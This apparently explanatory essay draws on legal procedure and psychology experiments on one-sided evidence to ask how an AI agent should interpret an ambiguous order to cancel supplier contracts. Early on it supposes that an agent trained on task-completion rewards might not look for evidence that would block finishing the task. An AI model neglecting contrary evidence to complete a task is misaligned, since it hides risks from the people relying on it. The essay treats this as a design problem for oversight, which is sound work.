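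An advocate will hide inconvenient evidence too, but the other advocate has a reason to uncover it. The result also doesn't depend entirely on paying agents only according to the decision. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extended the analysis to contracts that also reward the information agents provide. It found that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates.

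The argument applies only partly to AI. An agent earns no fee, and its software can log every search it makes, so a firm could check whether it had looked for evidence for Reading B. That removes much of the problem of hidden effort, which made the single investigator unreliable. But an agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks could have as little incentive to find evidence for Reading B as the investigator has to make the second finding, because that evidence would stand in the way of completing the cancellation. Fuller's theory also supports a different kind of opponent from Dewatripont and Tirole's. His opponent argues for the other reading, while theirs searches for evidence for it and therefore needs access to the places where that evidence might be.

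### A worked example

The following example and its numbers were invented for this reference. They show how much an interpreter that can either act or ask a question gains from hearing a second side.

Suppose Readings A and B are equally likely at the start. For each reading, a supporting document exists with probability 0.8 if the manager intended that reading and 0.4 if she did not. Given her intention, whether one document exists is independent of whether the other does. Anyone who looks for a document that exists will find it.

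With only one side, someone looks for the A document and nobody looks for the B document. The search finds the A document with probability 0.8 if Reading A is correct and 0.4 if Reading B is correct. Finding it raises the probability of A from 1/2 to 2/3, and not finding it raises the probability of B from 1/2 to 3/4.

With two sides, someone looks for each document. Suppose the A document turns up and the B document does not. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the manager intended A, and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 if she intended B. The probability of A is therefore 0.48 divided by 0.56, or about 0.86. The interpreter has seen the same document as before, but can be much more confident because someone looked for the other one and did not find it. If both turn up, they cancel out and the probability of A is 1/2.

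An error costs 10 and a question costs 2, and the manager always answers the question correctly. The interpreter should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 20 per cent. With two sides, it faces one of four situations:

| Documents found | How often | Probability of A | Cheaper choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 28% | 0.86 | Act on A | 1.43 |
| B only | 28% | 0.14 | Act on B | 1.43 |
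| Both | 32% | 0.50 | Ask | 2 |
| Neither | 12% | 0.50 | Ask | 2 |

Adding the second side doesn't make the interpreter's best guess more accurate. With one side, the interpreter guesses A when it finds the A document and B when it doesn't, and it is right 70 per cent of the time (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/4). With two sides, it is still right 70 per cent of the time, because it is right 6 times out of 7 in the 56 per cent of cases where only one document exists and half the time in the other 44 per cent.

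The two figures match because the documents are symmetrical. Finding a B document is exactly as strong a sign of B as finding an A document is of A, and the same holds for failing to find them. The B search can therefore cancel what the A search suggested but never outweigh it, so an interpreter that has guessed from the A search alone never has a reason to switch, and its accuracy stays the same. If the B document were stronger evidence, existing with probability 0.8 under Reading B but only 0.1 under Reading A, finding it would outweigh the A document, and hearing both sides would raise accuracy to 85 per cent.

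In the symmetrical case, a second side lets the interpreter tell which 44 per cent of cases are even. With one side, the chance of error is either 1/3 or 1/4. Both are above 20 per cent, so the interpreter should always ask, at a loss of 2.0 per instruction. With two sides, it can ask only in the even cases and act on the rest, which reduces the average loss to 1.68 (0.56 × 1.43 + 0.44 × 2).

At these costs, the second search is worth at most the 0.32 it saves. That saving depends heavily on the cost of a question. If a question cost less than 1.43, the interpreter would do best to ask every time, however many sides it had heard. If a question cost more than 5, it would never ask, and the average cost would be 3 whether it had heard one side or both. The second side saves the most, 0.73 per instruction, when a question costs 3.33. An opponent is therefore most useful when the cost of a question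 makes it best to ask sometimes but not always.

So far, the interpreter has known whether anyone looked for the B document. Now suppose that it finds the A document in a one-sided record and takes the lack of a challenge to mean that there is no contrary evidence. It then gives A a probability of 0.86, when the correct figure is 0.67. At 0.86, the expected loss from acting appears to be 1.43, which is less than the loss of 2 from asking, so the interpreter acts. It is wrong a third of the time and loses 3.33 on average.

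When the A document is missing, the same mistake leads the interpreter to treat the case as evenly balanced, so it asks the manager. Its average loss over all instructions is 2.8 (0.6 × 3.33 + 0.4 × 2). Ignoring the document and asking every time would reduce that to 2.

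## How much do people gain from hearing both sides?

The interpreter in the last example lost money by treating a one-sided record as if somebody had already challenged it. People make a similar mistake, even when they know they have not heard the other side. Psychologists have measured this by giving some people one party's case in a legal dispute and giving others both parties' cases. Hearing both sides clearly reduces bias, but it improves accuracy less than one might expect.

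### Predicting a jury's vote from half the case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, directly tested the effect of hearing only one side. Their first experiment used short summaries of six disputes based on real cases (two civil, two criminal and two over child custody). A group of 34 students read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. Another 106 read either the background alone or the background and one side's arguments. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors, all students who had read both sides, voted for the plaintiff, the prosecution or the mother, depending on the case. They also gave a low and a high estimate that they felt 90 per cent sure would contain the true number. A narrower range indicated greater confidence.

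The researchers made it easy for the one-sided readers to allow for the missing side. They repeatedly told these readers that the jurors had seen both sides' arguments, and that the side each reader received had been chosen at random. The arguments were also fairly predictable and added no facts to the background.

In one of the civil cases, a union representative named David Thornton visited a drugstore where he was used to talking to employees on the shop floor. The manager told him to see them in a back room during their breaks. Thornton refused, the manager called the police, and Thornton later sued for false arrest. His side relied on the practice of the previous three years, and the store relied on the union contract. The background already included the facts that the contract allowed the manager's demand and that the store had never enforced that rule before, so a student who had read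 only one side's argument could have worked out most of the other.

The students did not allow for it enough, as their averages across the six cases show. (The last column converts the researchers' proportions into votes.)

| What the students read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the 90 per cent range | Average error, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
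| Plaintiff's case only | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's case only | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both cases | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Readers who saw only one side leaned towards it. They also gave slightly narrower ranges than the students who had read everything, although they should have been less sure, because they had to guess half of the arguments as well as how the jurors reacted. The difference in width was statistically reliable but was only 0.7 of a vote.

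Reading both sides reduced the average error by 0.8 of a vote compared with reading only the plaintiff's case, but it made no difference compared with reading only the defendant's. The jurors gave the plaintiff between 9 and 10 votes on average, and even students who had read both cases guessed too high. The defendant's arguments apparently offset this tendency, bringing their readers' guesses down to roughly the right number. One-sided evidence can therefore produce a good answer by luck, if it offsets a mistake that people would have made anyway.

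The bias varied widely between cases. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only readers was 5.9 votes in one and 0.5 in another. It tended to be largest when the jurors split evenly and when other students rated the two sides' arguments as equally persuasive. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is plausible. In a lopsided dispute, the background is enough to reveal the answer, as the ledger is when the firm has discontinued a supplier's product.

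Brenner and colleagues then tried something closer to a trial. They filmed actors playing the lawyers in the two civil cases, with almost four minutes of argument for each side, and showed the films to 203 students. The average prediction was 12.6 votes for the plaintiff among students who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer, 9.9 among those who saw both lawyers, and 7.7 among those who saw only the defendant's. The gap between the two one-sided groups was 4.9 votes, compared with 3.6 for the written versions of the same cases. One-sided viewers again gave narrower ranges. Their predictions were off from the true vote by about 4.8 votes, compared with 4.4 for two-sided viewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

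### Asking about the side that nobody heard

The last of these experiments tested a possible remedy. All 149 students read only one side of each civil case. Before making their prediction, half of them ticked one of five boxes to show whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had just read. The gap between the predictions of plaintiff-only and defendant-only readers was 7.1 votes among students who did not answer this question and 2.7 votes among those who did.

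Their answers help explain why such a small step worked. On average, they rated the unseen side only slightly weaker than the side they had read. So they had apparently given the missing case little thought until somebody asked, rather than dismissing it as weak. Most also understood the general principle, since 60 per cent said that seeing both sides would make them more confident. The students in the earlier experiments had shown the opposite pattern.

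The question did more than push everyone towards an even split. In one of the cases, it moved the plaintiff-only readers from 10.5 votes to 8.6, further from the halfway mark of 10. However, a smaller gap between two groups doesn't show that either is right, and the researchers did not report whether the predictions came closer to the true vote.

These experiments also treated a vote as the correct answer. That makes sense for a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case. But even if 12 out of 20 students side with Thornton, the arrest could still have been lawful, and a majority of colleagues could likewise be mistaken about what the purchasing manager meant.

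Thornton's case is the closest these experiments come to contract interpretation. It sets the wording of a term against three years of conduct, and courts face a similar problem when a contract's express terms conflict with the parties' course of performance. Without the extra question, hearing one side or the other moved predictions by at least 4.9 votes in both civil cases, so one-sided argument can sway people substantially in a dispute that depends partly on a contract. But the students were predicting who would win a claim for false arrest, not deciding what the contract meant, and neither side disputed that it allowed the manager's demand.

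The arguments also contained no new facts, so the results don't measure how much people lose when only the missing party knows something important. The results are relevant to contributions like the exporter's argument about price in *Frigaliment*, but not to ones like the exporter's private conversation with the importer's go-between. Similarly, a question about the case for keeping each supplier might lead the manager's assistant to think of Reading B, but he would not learn about the spring reorder plan from it.

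### When half the information seems like enough

Brenner's students knew they had seen only half of the arguments, but in ordinary life people often don't know that anything is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied that situation in *The illusion of information adequacy*. They had 1,261 people in the United States read online about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral piece of information. Everyone else read the neutral information and only one side's three arguments.

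In the control group, 55 per cent recommended a merger, compared with about 88 per cent of people who had read only the arguments for merging and about 23 per cent of those who had read only the arguments against. Both one-sided groups rated the adequacy of their information as highly as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. On average, they expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them.

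Nothing in the article hinted that half of the arguments were missing, so it would be harsh to call these readers careless. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of any hint may make the result seem obvious to some people, but they reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position. The purchasing manager is, because her knowledge of the firm's suppliers seems complete to her.

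Some of the one-sided readers then received a second article with the arguments they had missed. The researchers expected them to stick to their first recommendation, and around two thirds did. But enough people changed their minds that the two groups combined recommended a merger about as often as the control group. Their confidence also fell, from 71 to 67. Hearing the other side late seems to have helped them nearly as much as hearing it at the start.

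People changed their minds easily, which is a better result than Fuller's theory would suggest, since he thought that a judge's early impression tends to harden into a conclusion. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that this happened because the school was fictional and people had no earlier opinions about it. They contrast the school with capital punishment, on which many people hold strong views before an experiment begins.

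Experiments on jurors give Fuller more support. The psychologists Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo tested whether a tentative leaning towards one verdict would affect how people viewed new evidence. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports that their first experiment had 126 students and their second had 148 prospective jurors from a Wisconsin courthouse. According to an account on Newswise, 75 per cent of the students and 85 per cent of the prospective jurors distorted new evidence at least somewhat in favour of the verdict they were leaning towards. They distorted it more when they were more confident in that verdict, and the prospective jurors' distortion was about twice as large as the students'. The researchers thought the prospective jurors had brought stronger beliefs with them.

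These results are compatible with Gehlbach's. A person can interpret new evidence too favourably to the side they first preferred and still change sides if the evidence is strong enough. This bias is more dangerous when the evidence is only moderately strong, because even a small bias may then determine which side they choose.

### When a weak opponent makes things worse

Hearing a second side can also make people more confident in the first. In four experiments reported in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) measured how people's confidence changed as they heard one side of a dispute and then the other. Some of the second cases were weak, though people who judged them separately thought they gave the second side a little support. When people heard these weak cases after the first side's case, their confidence in the first side often increased, and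 this was more likely when the first case was strong.

McKenzie and colleagues explain that listeners assume each party to a dispute is presenting a summary biased in its own favour, so a case weaker than they expect counts against the party that made it. When it was clear that a weak case was an unbiased summary, people moved in the direction that the evidence pointed. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) discusses the same pattern and connects it with research on how people make judgements in social settings.

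The reaction can be sensible, for much the same reason that the buyer in Milgrom and Roberts's theory is right to treat an owner's silence as bad news. But this is true only if the opponent has looked properly. Suppose a junior employee in operations, who has not seen the reorder plan, tells the manager that "some of these might be seasonal" and cannot name one. The manager may decide that if this is the best argument for Reading B, a 90-day rule must be safe. She would have been better off hearing nothing, because the weakness of the objection reflects only how little the employee knows.

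### Do opposing lawyers find more evidence?

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the material for both sides. A real opponent also has to find it. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested whether opposing lawyers are better at finding it than neutral ones. They had previously studied whether the adversarial process can counteract a judge's bias.

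In one experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a criminal case. One man had knocked another down after an argument in a tavern, and the man he knocked down stabbed him with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether the stabbing was justified as self-defence. Half of the students worked for a client and stood to earn more money if their side won. The other half worked for the court and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

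Each student had five chances to buy facts with points that he or she had a reason to save. Each new fact took more points than the last, just as a real investigation gets harder once a lawyer has found the obvious evidence. The researchers set the share of facts that would help at a quarter for some students and at a half or three quarters for others. Each student then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

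Students working for a client searched harder than the court's lawyers only when few of the facts they found were helpful. When only a quarter were helpful, they bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the court's lawyers in the same position. When at least half were helpful, they bought about as many as the court's lawyers did, and the differences could have been due to chance.

The lawyers' roles had a much stronger effect on what they passed on. Those working for the court presented nearly the same balance of facts as they had found, while those working for clients left out almost everything that hurt their side. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from two lawyers together.

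| Who the two lawyers worked for | Balance of the facts they found | Balance of the facts they presented |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the court | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Both for the court | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Opposing clients | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Opposing clients | 25–75 | 36–64 |
| One for a client, one for the court | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One for a client, one for the court | 25–75 | 33–67 |
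| One for a client, one for the court | 75–25 | 88–12 |

(In the last three rows, the first number is the share of facts that favoured the client.)

When two partisan lawyers argued a case whose facts favoured one side, the judge saw a closer case than the facts supported. Most of this shift arose because the side with the weaker case bought more facts. Lawyers with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which a quarter, or about 6.9, helped their side. Lawyers with the stronger case bought 17, of which three quarters, or about 12.8, helped theirs. If each lawyer presented only the helpful facts, the weaker side would supply 6.9 of the 19.7 presented, or 35 per cent, which is almost exactly what the researchers observed.

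Whether this is a benefit depends on why the facts were unequal. The other side's extra effort corrects an accident if one side's evidence happened to turn up first, but makes a clear case look doubtful if the facts were unequal because one side was right. Lind and colleagues recognised this drawback. Similarly, *Adversarial Decision Making* concludes from theory that if a court cannot perfectly tell which side's interpretation is more likely, its decisions are biased towards the less likely one.

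The pairs with only one partisan resemble the supplier case more closely. Adding a neutral lawyer to a partisan one did not restore the balance, because the neutral lawyer contributed facts for both sides and the partisan for only one. An AI that searches impartially but starts from records that already favour Reading A could have the same problem, because a fair sample of further evidence would dilute the original bias without removing it.

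Every kind of pair of lawyers in the experiment presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between them, so the experiment didn't show that opposing lawyers put more facts before a judge. It measured only what the lawyers presented, not whether a judge would have decided correctly.

The experiment may also have underestimated what a motivated opponent can do. The students could buy more facts, but the researchers fixed the proportion that would be helpful, so a student could not raise it by searching more cleverly. The exporter in *Frigaliment*, by contrast, could choose where to look for trade witnesses.

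Real lawyers, however, do not always look at the evidence. A study summarised by National Affairs used records from digital evidence platforms in four Texas counties and found that a substantial number of defence lawyers in felony cases between 2018 and 2020 never opened the evidence that prosecutors disclosed to them. If a lawyer has not opened a piece of evidence, the judge cannot infer much from the lawyer's failure to object to it.

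People who go through an adversarial procedure tend to think well of it. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they were charged with something they knew they hadn't done. The students considered an adversarial hearing fairer than a non-adversarial one, and its verdict more accurate. Their opinions are a good reason to give people such a hearing, but they don't show that its verdicts are more accurate.

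### What taking a side does to people

Opponents bring evidence and arguments, but they also tend to start believing their own case. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, measured this with 391 students in his business law classes at two American law schools. In groups of three, one student argued a real insider-trading case for the government, one argued for the defendant, Newman, and one played a Supreme Court justice. Afterwards, all three predicted which side would win in the Supreme Court.

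Half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had represented Newman. Their roles were random and both groups had the same materials, so the gap of 30 percentage points means that at least one group's predictions were biased. In most of the classes, students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. The gap was about the same among students who had known their roles for five days.

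The students playing justices came out in between, with 40 per cent predicting that the government would win. Defenders of the adversarial process would hope for roughly this result, since the process relies on a neutral person to decide after listening to two biased ones. The bias does more damage when the advocate also gives advice, because a client who asks her own lawyer about her chances gets a prediction already influenced by the lawyer's role.

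Relying on a witness to be neutral is also a problem for a judge. In an experiment published in 2013 and described in UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues offered experts two days of real training in exchange for paid work on the files of sexually violent offenders. The training drew 118 experts. When participants returned weeks later, they met a real lawyer and were all given the same four files. Half believed they were working for the prosecution, and half for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher scores on two scales commonly used in court proceedings.

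In that experiment, a judge who heard both a prosecution expert and a defence expert would at least have learned that they disagreed, while a judge who heard only one would have received a biased score that looked like a neutral measurement. A witness to a trade usage could mislead a judge in the same way if he sincerely believes what helps the side that called him.

*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role affects not only people's predictions and scores but also how they interpret evidence, what they believe, and their motivations and emotions. *The Adversarial Mindset* (Simon, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) argues that competition itself causes this kind of distortion by leading contestants to take a self-serving view of their situation. If this is right, someone the firm assigned to argue for Reading B might soon be a poor judge of whether Reading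 B is correct, even with no stake in the supplier.

Spamann also tested a simple remedy. In two of the six semesters, half of the students saw a message before making their predictions. It reminded them that they had been acting as advocates and asked for their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the message and 31 without it. The difference is well within the margin of error, but that margin is wide enough that the experiment could have missed a real effect.

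More specific tasks have worked better. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment in which people playing the parties to a lawsuit wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and this eliminated the bias. They were not acting as lawyers, and their dispute was about facts, so the remedy might not carry over to lawyers arguing about the law. Still, the task is similar to the question that worked for Brenner's one-sided readers. Both direct people to a particular weakness or missing argument, whereas a reminder to be neutral leaves them to work out what they have overlooked.

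## How does the law protect itself when only one side appears?

Litigants who wrote down the weaknesses of their own case judged it more fairly, and courts demand something similar from lawyers who appear unopposed. In an ex parte proceeding, the court hears one side without the other present. Judges hold these proceedings for urgent injunctions and surveillance orders. Disability-benefit hearings also lack an opponent, because the government usually sends nobody to argue against the claim. In all these settings, the usual rules change to make up for some of what an opponent would have done. Legislators and judges did not have AI agents in mind, so we can only infer how their rules would apply to the supplier case.

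### Urgent orders without notice

In *Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe* (1988), a leading English case, Lord Justice Balcombe of the Court of Appeal gave two reasons for hearing only one side. The matter may be too urgent to wait, or a warning may prompt the other side to do what the applicant wants to prevent. The second reason applied in *Derma Med Limited & Anor v Dr Zack Ally & Ors*, also a Court of Appeal case. In 2023, a judge had granted an injunction against a doctor without notice because there was a strong inference that he would conceal what he had done if warned.

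In an ordinary case, a lawyer can leave it to the opponent to find the facts on the other side. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which Nebraska adopted as *Candor toward the tribunal* (Nebraska Judicial Branch), requires lawyers to disclose directly adverse legal authority but not to give an impartial account of the case. Paragraph (d) changes this for ex parte proceedings, where only one side appears. The lawyer must then tell the court all the material facts the lawyer knows that would help it make an informed decision, including those unfavorable to the client. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that no opponent is there to bring out contrary facts, so without this duty the judge would depend entirely on the lawyer who appeared.

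The English duty of "full and frank disclosure" goes further. In *Brink's Mat*, Lord Justice Ralph Gibson explained that the duty covers facts the applicant would have learned from proper inquiries, as well as those the applicant knew. How much inquiry is proper depends on the case the applicant is making, the order's probable effect on the defendant, and the time available. The court decides which facts are material, so an applicant can't defend an omission by saying that the fact seemed unimportant.

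The applicant also has to point out the weaknesses in its case. A judgment quoted in RPC's *Full and frank disclosure means more* holds that the applicant can't just put a document in the bundle, but must draw attention to the features of the evidence or the law that could most undermine its application. In another judgment, quoted by the law firm Harneys, the court insisted that the absent party's likely case "still needs to be articulated and understood", however strongly the judge may favour the applicant. The applicant must therefore do part of the fact-finding an opponent would have done, and also state the opponent's argument.

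### Omissions and their consequences

*Brink's Mat* arose from a 1983 robbery of gold bullion worth about £25 million at Heathrow Airport. The company believed that money from the gold had helped to buy a London property, Cyclops Wharf, and later sought an injunction to preserve the property's proceeds. Stephen Kay, one of the defendants, was a close friend of a solicitor who had run property deals with that money. The company did not tell the judge that Kay had apparently been frank with loss adjusters about his relationship with the solicitor. His frankness was relevant to whether he had known where the money came from.

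The Court of Appeal found the omission innocent but material. It kept the injunction because the first judge would have made the same order at once if he had known the omitted facts. Balcombe explained that discharging an order deprives the applicant of an improper advantage and deters others, but he did not want the rule itself to become "an instrument of injustice".

The case also dealt with how an applicant should describe an incomplete record. The company's barrister had told the first judge that his information came from the police and that there was more he did not know. The company left this out of the sworn statement it filed afterwards, and the Court of Appeal treated the omission as a defect.

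Other applicants have lost their orders for failing to disclose relevant facts. The Court of Appeal's *Valbonne Estates v Cityvalue Estates* (2022) describes how a judge discharged an injunction over four undisclosed matters that might well have affected the outcome, then refused to reimpose it. According to Lewis Silkin's *High Court discharges freezing and imaging orders* (2025), two food companies lost a worldwide freezing injunction for the same reason. Farrer & Co's *Full and frank disclosure* argues from three 2025 cases that English courts are becoming less tolerant of non-disclosure, though they remain flexible about minor procedural errors.

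These cases show that judges enforce the duty, but not how often applicants comply with it. A court usually learns about an omission when the defendant appears and points it out, so the duty relies on a real opponent turning up later. An omission the defendant never discovers won't appear in the case reports. Counting accusations wouldn't help much either. In *Brink's Mat*, Lord Justice Slade suspected that some defendants were alleging non-disclosure on slender grounds because they had little hope of winning on the merits.

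In the supplier case, the purchasing manager and the AI could each owe a version of this duty. The manager is like an applicant when she gives the instruction, and so is the AI when it asks her to approve the cancellations. The AI could meet its duty in a few sentences. It would tell her that it had read "no longer use" as 90 days without an order, mention the seasonal supplier at the top of its message rather than in a long list, and add that it had not seen the operations department's purchasing plans.

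The American version of the duty would not reveal the spring reorder plan, because neither the manager nor the AI knows about it. The English version might, since asking operations seems a proper inquiry before ending a contract that the firm may depend on, and an end-of-quarter deadline probably leaves time to ask. But the duty to inquire has limits. The Court of Appeal refused to treat Brink's Mat as knowing the contents of police witness statements when there was no proof it had seen them.

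### Orders that expire

American federal courts also limit how long a one-sided order can last. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65* summarises the rule on temporary restraining orders, which a court may issue without notice only if a sworn statement sets out specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also certify what they did to give notice and why the court should not require it. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it.

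Once the court grants the order, the burden is on the applicant. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, as reprinted by the University of Iowa, requires the court to hold a hearing with both sides at the earliest possible time. If the applicant does not pursue the matter there, the court must dissolve the order. The other side can also ask the court to dissolve the order before that hearing, on two days' notice to the applicant.

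The applicant must also give security, money or a guarantee to cover the costs and damages of anyone later found to have been wrongly restrained. The text reprinted by EDRM exempts the federal government. In England, the applicant usually promises to pay damages instead, as Brink's Mat did.

An order that lasts only a short time gives the absent party a chance to contest the applicant's case before the court makes a lasting decision. Security compensates the absent party if the order was a mistake, and it gives the applicant a financial reason to look for weaknesses in its own case before going to court.

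Judges do change these orders after hearing both sides. In *Derma Med*, a second judge discharged the doctor's injunction in October 2023 and refused to grant another. But it is hard to tell from such reversals how often the first judge was wrong, because a court may discharge even a justified order to penalise the applicant for an omission. The *Derma Med* hearing also came almost four months after the original application, which is a long time to be bound by a provisional decision.

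An AI that copied this safeguard would prefer a step the firm could reverse. It might stop placing new orders with the seasonal supplier, or draft the cancellation without sending it. It also matters what happens if nobody replies. If the AI tells operations that it will cancel in 14 days unless someone objects, the contract could end just because the head of operations is on holiday. Under the federal rule, the restraint ends if the applicant does nothing. The equivalent would be to pause orders for 14 days, then resume them unless the manager checked with operations and confirmed the cancellation.

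Even a pause could do harm if the supplier heard about it and sold its spring capacity to someone else, so an unsent draft is safer. An AI has no money to put up as security, but the firm could charge the cost of any mistaken cancellation to the manager's budget. She would then have more reason to check with operations first, though she might also leave some useless contracts running for fear of the bill.

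### A court whose targets never appear

Expiry dates and duties of disclosure work less well when the absent party will never appear. This is usually the case in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which the US Congress created in 1978 under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The government is ordinarily the only party before the court, as Chin explains in the *Yale Law Journal*. According to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, the target of an order cannot attend the hearing and does not learn that the order exists.

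Some members of Congress saw the difficulty at the time. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) quotes Representative George Danielson, who asked who would be the "counter-advocate" when the government applied for a surveillance order, and answered that there would be none. The comparison with search warrants, which judges also issue after hearing only the government, reassured most of his colleagues. But the target of an ordinary warrant gets notice and can challenge it, while the target of a surveillance order gets notice only in the rare cases where the government uses the results in a prosecution.

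The government must persuade the court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2001, after errors in many applications, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) introduced an internal check on the facts, the Woods Procedures. The Reiss Center's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020) describes them as a response to the lack of a traditional adversarial process. An agent preparing an application must keep a "Woods File" with a supporting document for every factual statement. The agent then signs a form confirming the application's accuracy, and a supervisor checks the file and signs too.

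### What the Inspector General counted

In 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. His office then began checking other applications, and Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The figures for the Page applications come from WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*, and those in the last row come from the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications*.

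| Review | What the reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector General, December 2019 | Four applications concerning Page | 17 significant errors or omissions |
| Inspector General, March 2020 | 29 other applications, compared with their Woods Files | 4 files missing, and problems in all 25 of the rest, averaging about 20 each |
| Existing FBI and Justice Department reviews, 2014–2019 | 42 applications, compared with any support the field office could gather | About 390 problems in 39 applications, and none in the other 3 |
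| Later Justice Department reviews | 30 accuracy reviews | Material errors or omissions in two applications |

Horowitz and his staff recorded a problem if the Woods File contradicted a statement, failed to support it clearly, or contained no document for it, so the average of 20 problems is not a count of false statements. They did not look for support elsewhere, and some of the statements may have been true and well documented in another file. They also did not judge whether a problem was material or would have changed the court's decision. And they picked the 29 applications by judgement from more than 700, so the average may not hold for the others.

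The older reviews found about half as many problems per application, but field offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check and had time to find documents. The older reviews also counted typographical errors. None of the roughly 390 problems was recorded as material, but about 250 came from FBI reviews whose results the Justice Department's lawyers had not formally received, and the FBI had not asked those lawyers to decide which problems were material.

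The March 2020 results are good evidence that agents were not following the procedure, but weak evidence about how often the court approved surveillance that it should have refused. Horowitz noted that the Woods Procedures do not focus on whether an application is complete, and his staff did not check whether agents had left out relevant information. The 2019 review did look for omissions. It involved more than a million documents and over 170 interviews, though it also covered other parts of the same investigation (DOJ OIG, 2019). Few organisations could search that thoroughly for missing facts every time.

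An AI could follow the Woods Procedures perfectly and still cancel the seasonal supplier's contract. It would attach a ledger entry to each cancellation, and this supplier's entry would correctly show no order in the last 90 days. Requiring a cited record for every claim would help stop the AI from inventing facts, but would not reveal that operations planned to reorder.

### An adviser for the absent side

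After Edward Snowden revealed secret surveillance programmes in 2013, Congress gave the surveillance court a partial substitute for an opponent. Since 2015, the court has had a panel of outside experts who can serve as an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court". Under section 1803(i) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the court must appoint one when an application presents a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds that an appointment is not appropriate. It may appoint one in any other case. The adviser can present arguments for privacy and civil liberties, as well as technical information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists both lawyers and technologists, with designations as recent as February 2026.

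The adviser's main role is to argue for the rival reading, as an opponent would. Patel and Koreh counted 17 appointments in 13 cases over roughly five years, compared with two appointments in the 35 years before Snowden's disclosures. No published decision showed an adviser taking part in an application to monitor a particular person. The judges mostly rejected the advisers' arguments and sided with the government. When they did require changes, it was usually because overwhelming evidence showed that the government had broken existing rules.

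Patel and Koreh conclude that the reform has had limited success. They judged it partly by whether the court became less likely to accept the government's position, which was the reformers' aim. But this does not measure accuracy, since the government will sometimes be right. Much of the record is also secret, and the advisers' briefs were public in only six of the 13 cases. Patel and Koreh credit the advisers with making judges engage seriously with civil-liberties arguments, which is valuable even when the judge agrees with the government.

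Judges could also decide that they did not need an adviser. In June 2015, the government asked to continue collecting telephone records under a law that had expired two days before Congress passed its replacement. Judge Dennis Saylor accepted that the legal question was novel or significant, but he declined to appoint an adviser because he thought the question had only one reasonable answer. Patel and Koreh object that Congress's test was novelty or significance, not difficulty. Saylor may have been right about the law, but a judge who has heard only one side is badly placed to decide whether the other side has a reasonable argument.

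A second case shows what a judge can miss when only one side appears. The 2015 law let the government collect call records for a suspect's number, then for the numbers in contact with it, then for the numbers in contact with those. Judge Thomas Hogan considered how much suspicion the government needed at each step, but not how the National Security Agency used its wide discretion to decide which numbers counted as "in contact". Patel and Koreh think an adviser could have raised the issue, but Hogan does not appear to have considered appointing one for that part of the case.

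In 2024, Congress limited advisers to the specific issues that the court identifies, so an adviser in a case like Hogan's might not be free to raise a question the judge had missed. But it also required the presiding judge to designate lawyers to review applications to monitor Americans. These lawyers assess whether the evidence is sufficient and report any material weaknesses. They can also recommend that the government supply more information, which makes their role closer to that of an opponent who tests the facts.

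A firm could likewise appoint someone to argue for Reading B before its AI cancels a contract. The surveillance court's experience suggests that this decision should not depend on the AI's confidence, because the AI, like Saylor, could easily conclude that there was only one reasonable answer. A better trigger would be a feature of the task, such as a cancellation that the firm could not undo. The objector could be a person or, as some experiments have tried, a second model. Either should be able to see operations' records and be free to raise points that the AI has not thought of.

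### A judge who works for both sides

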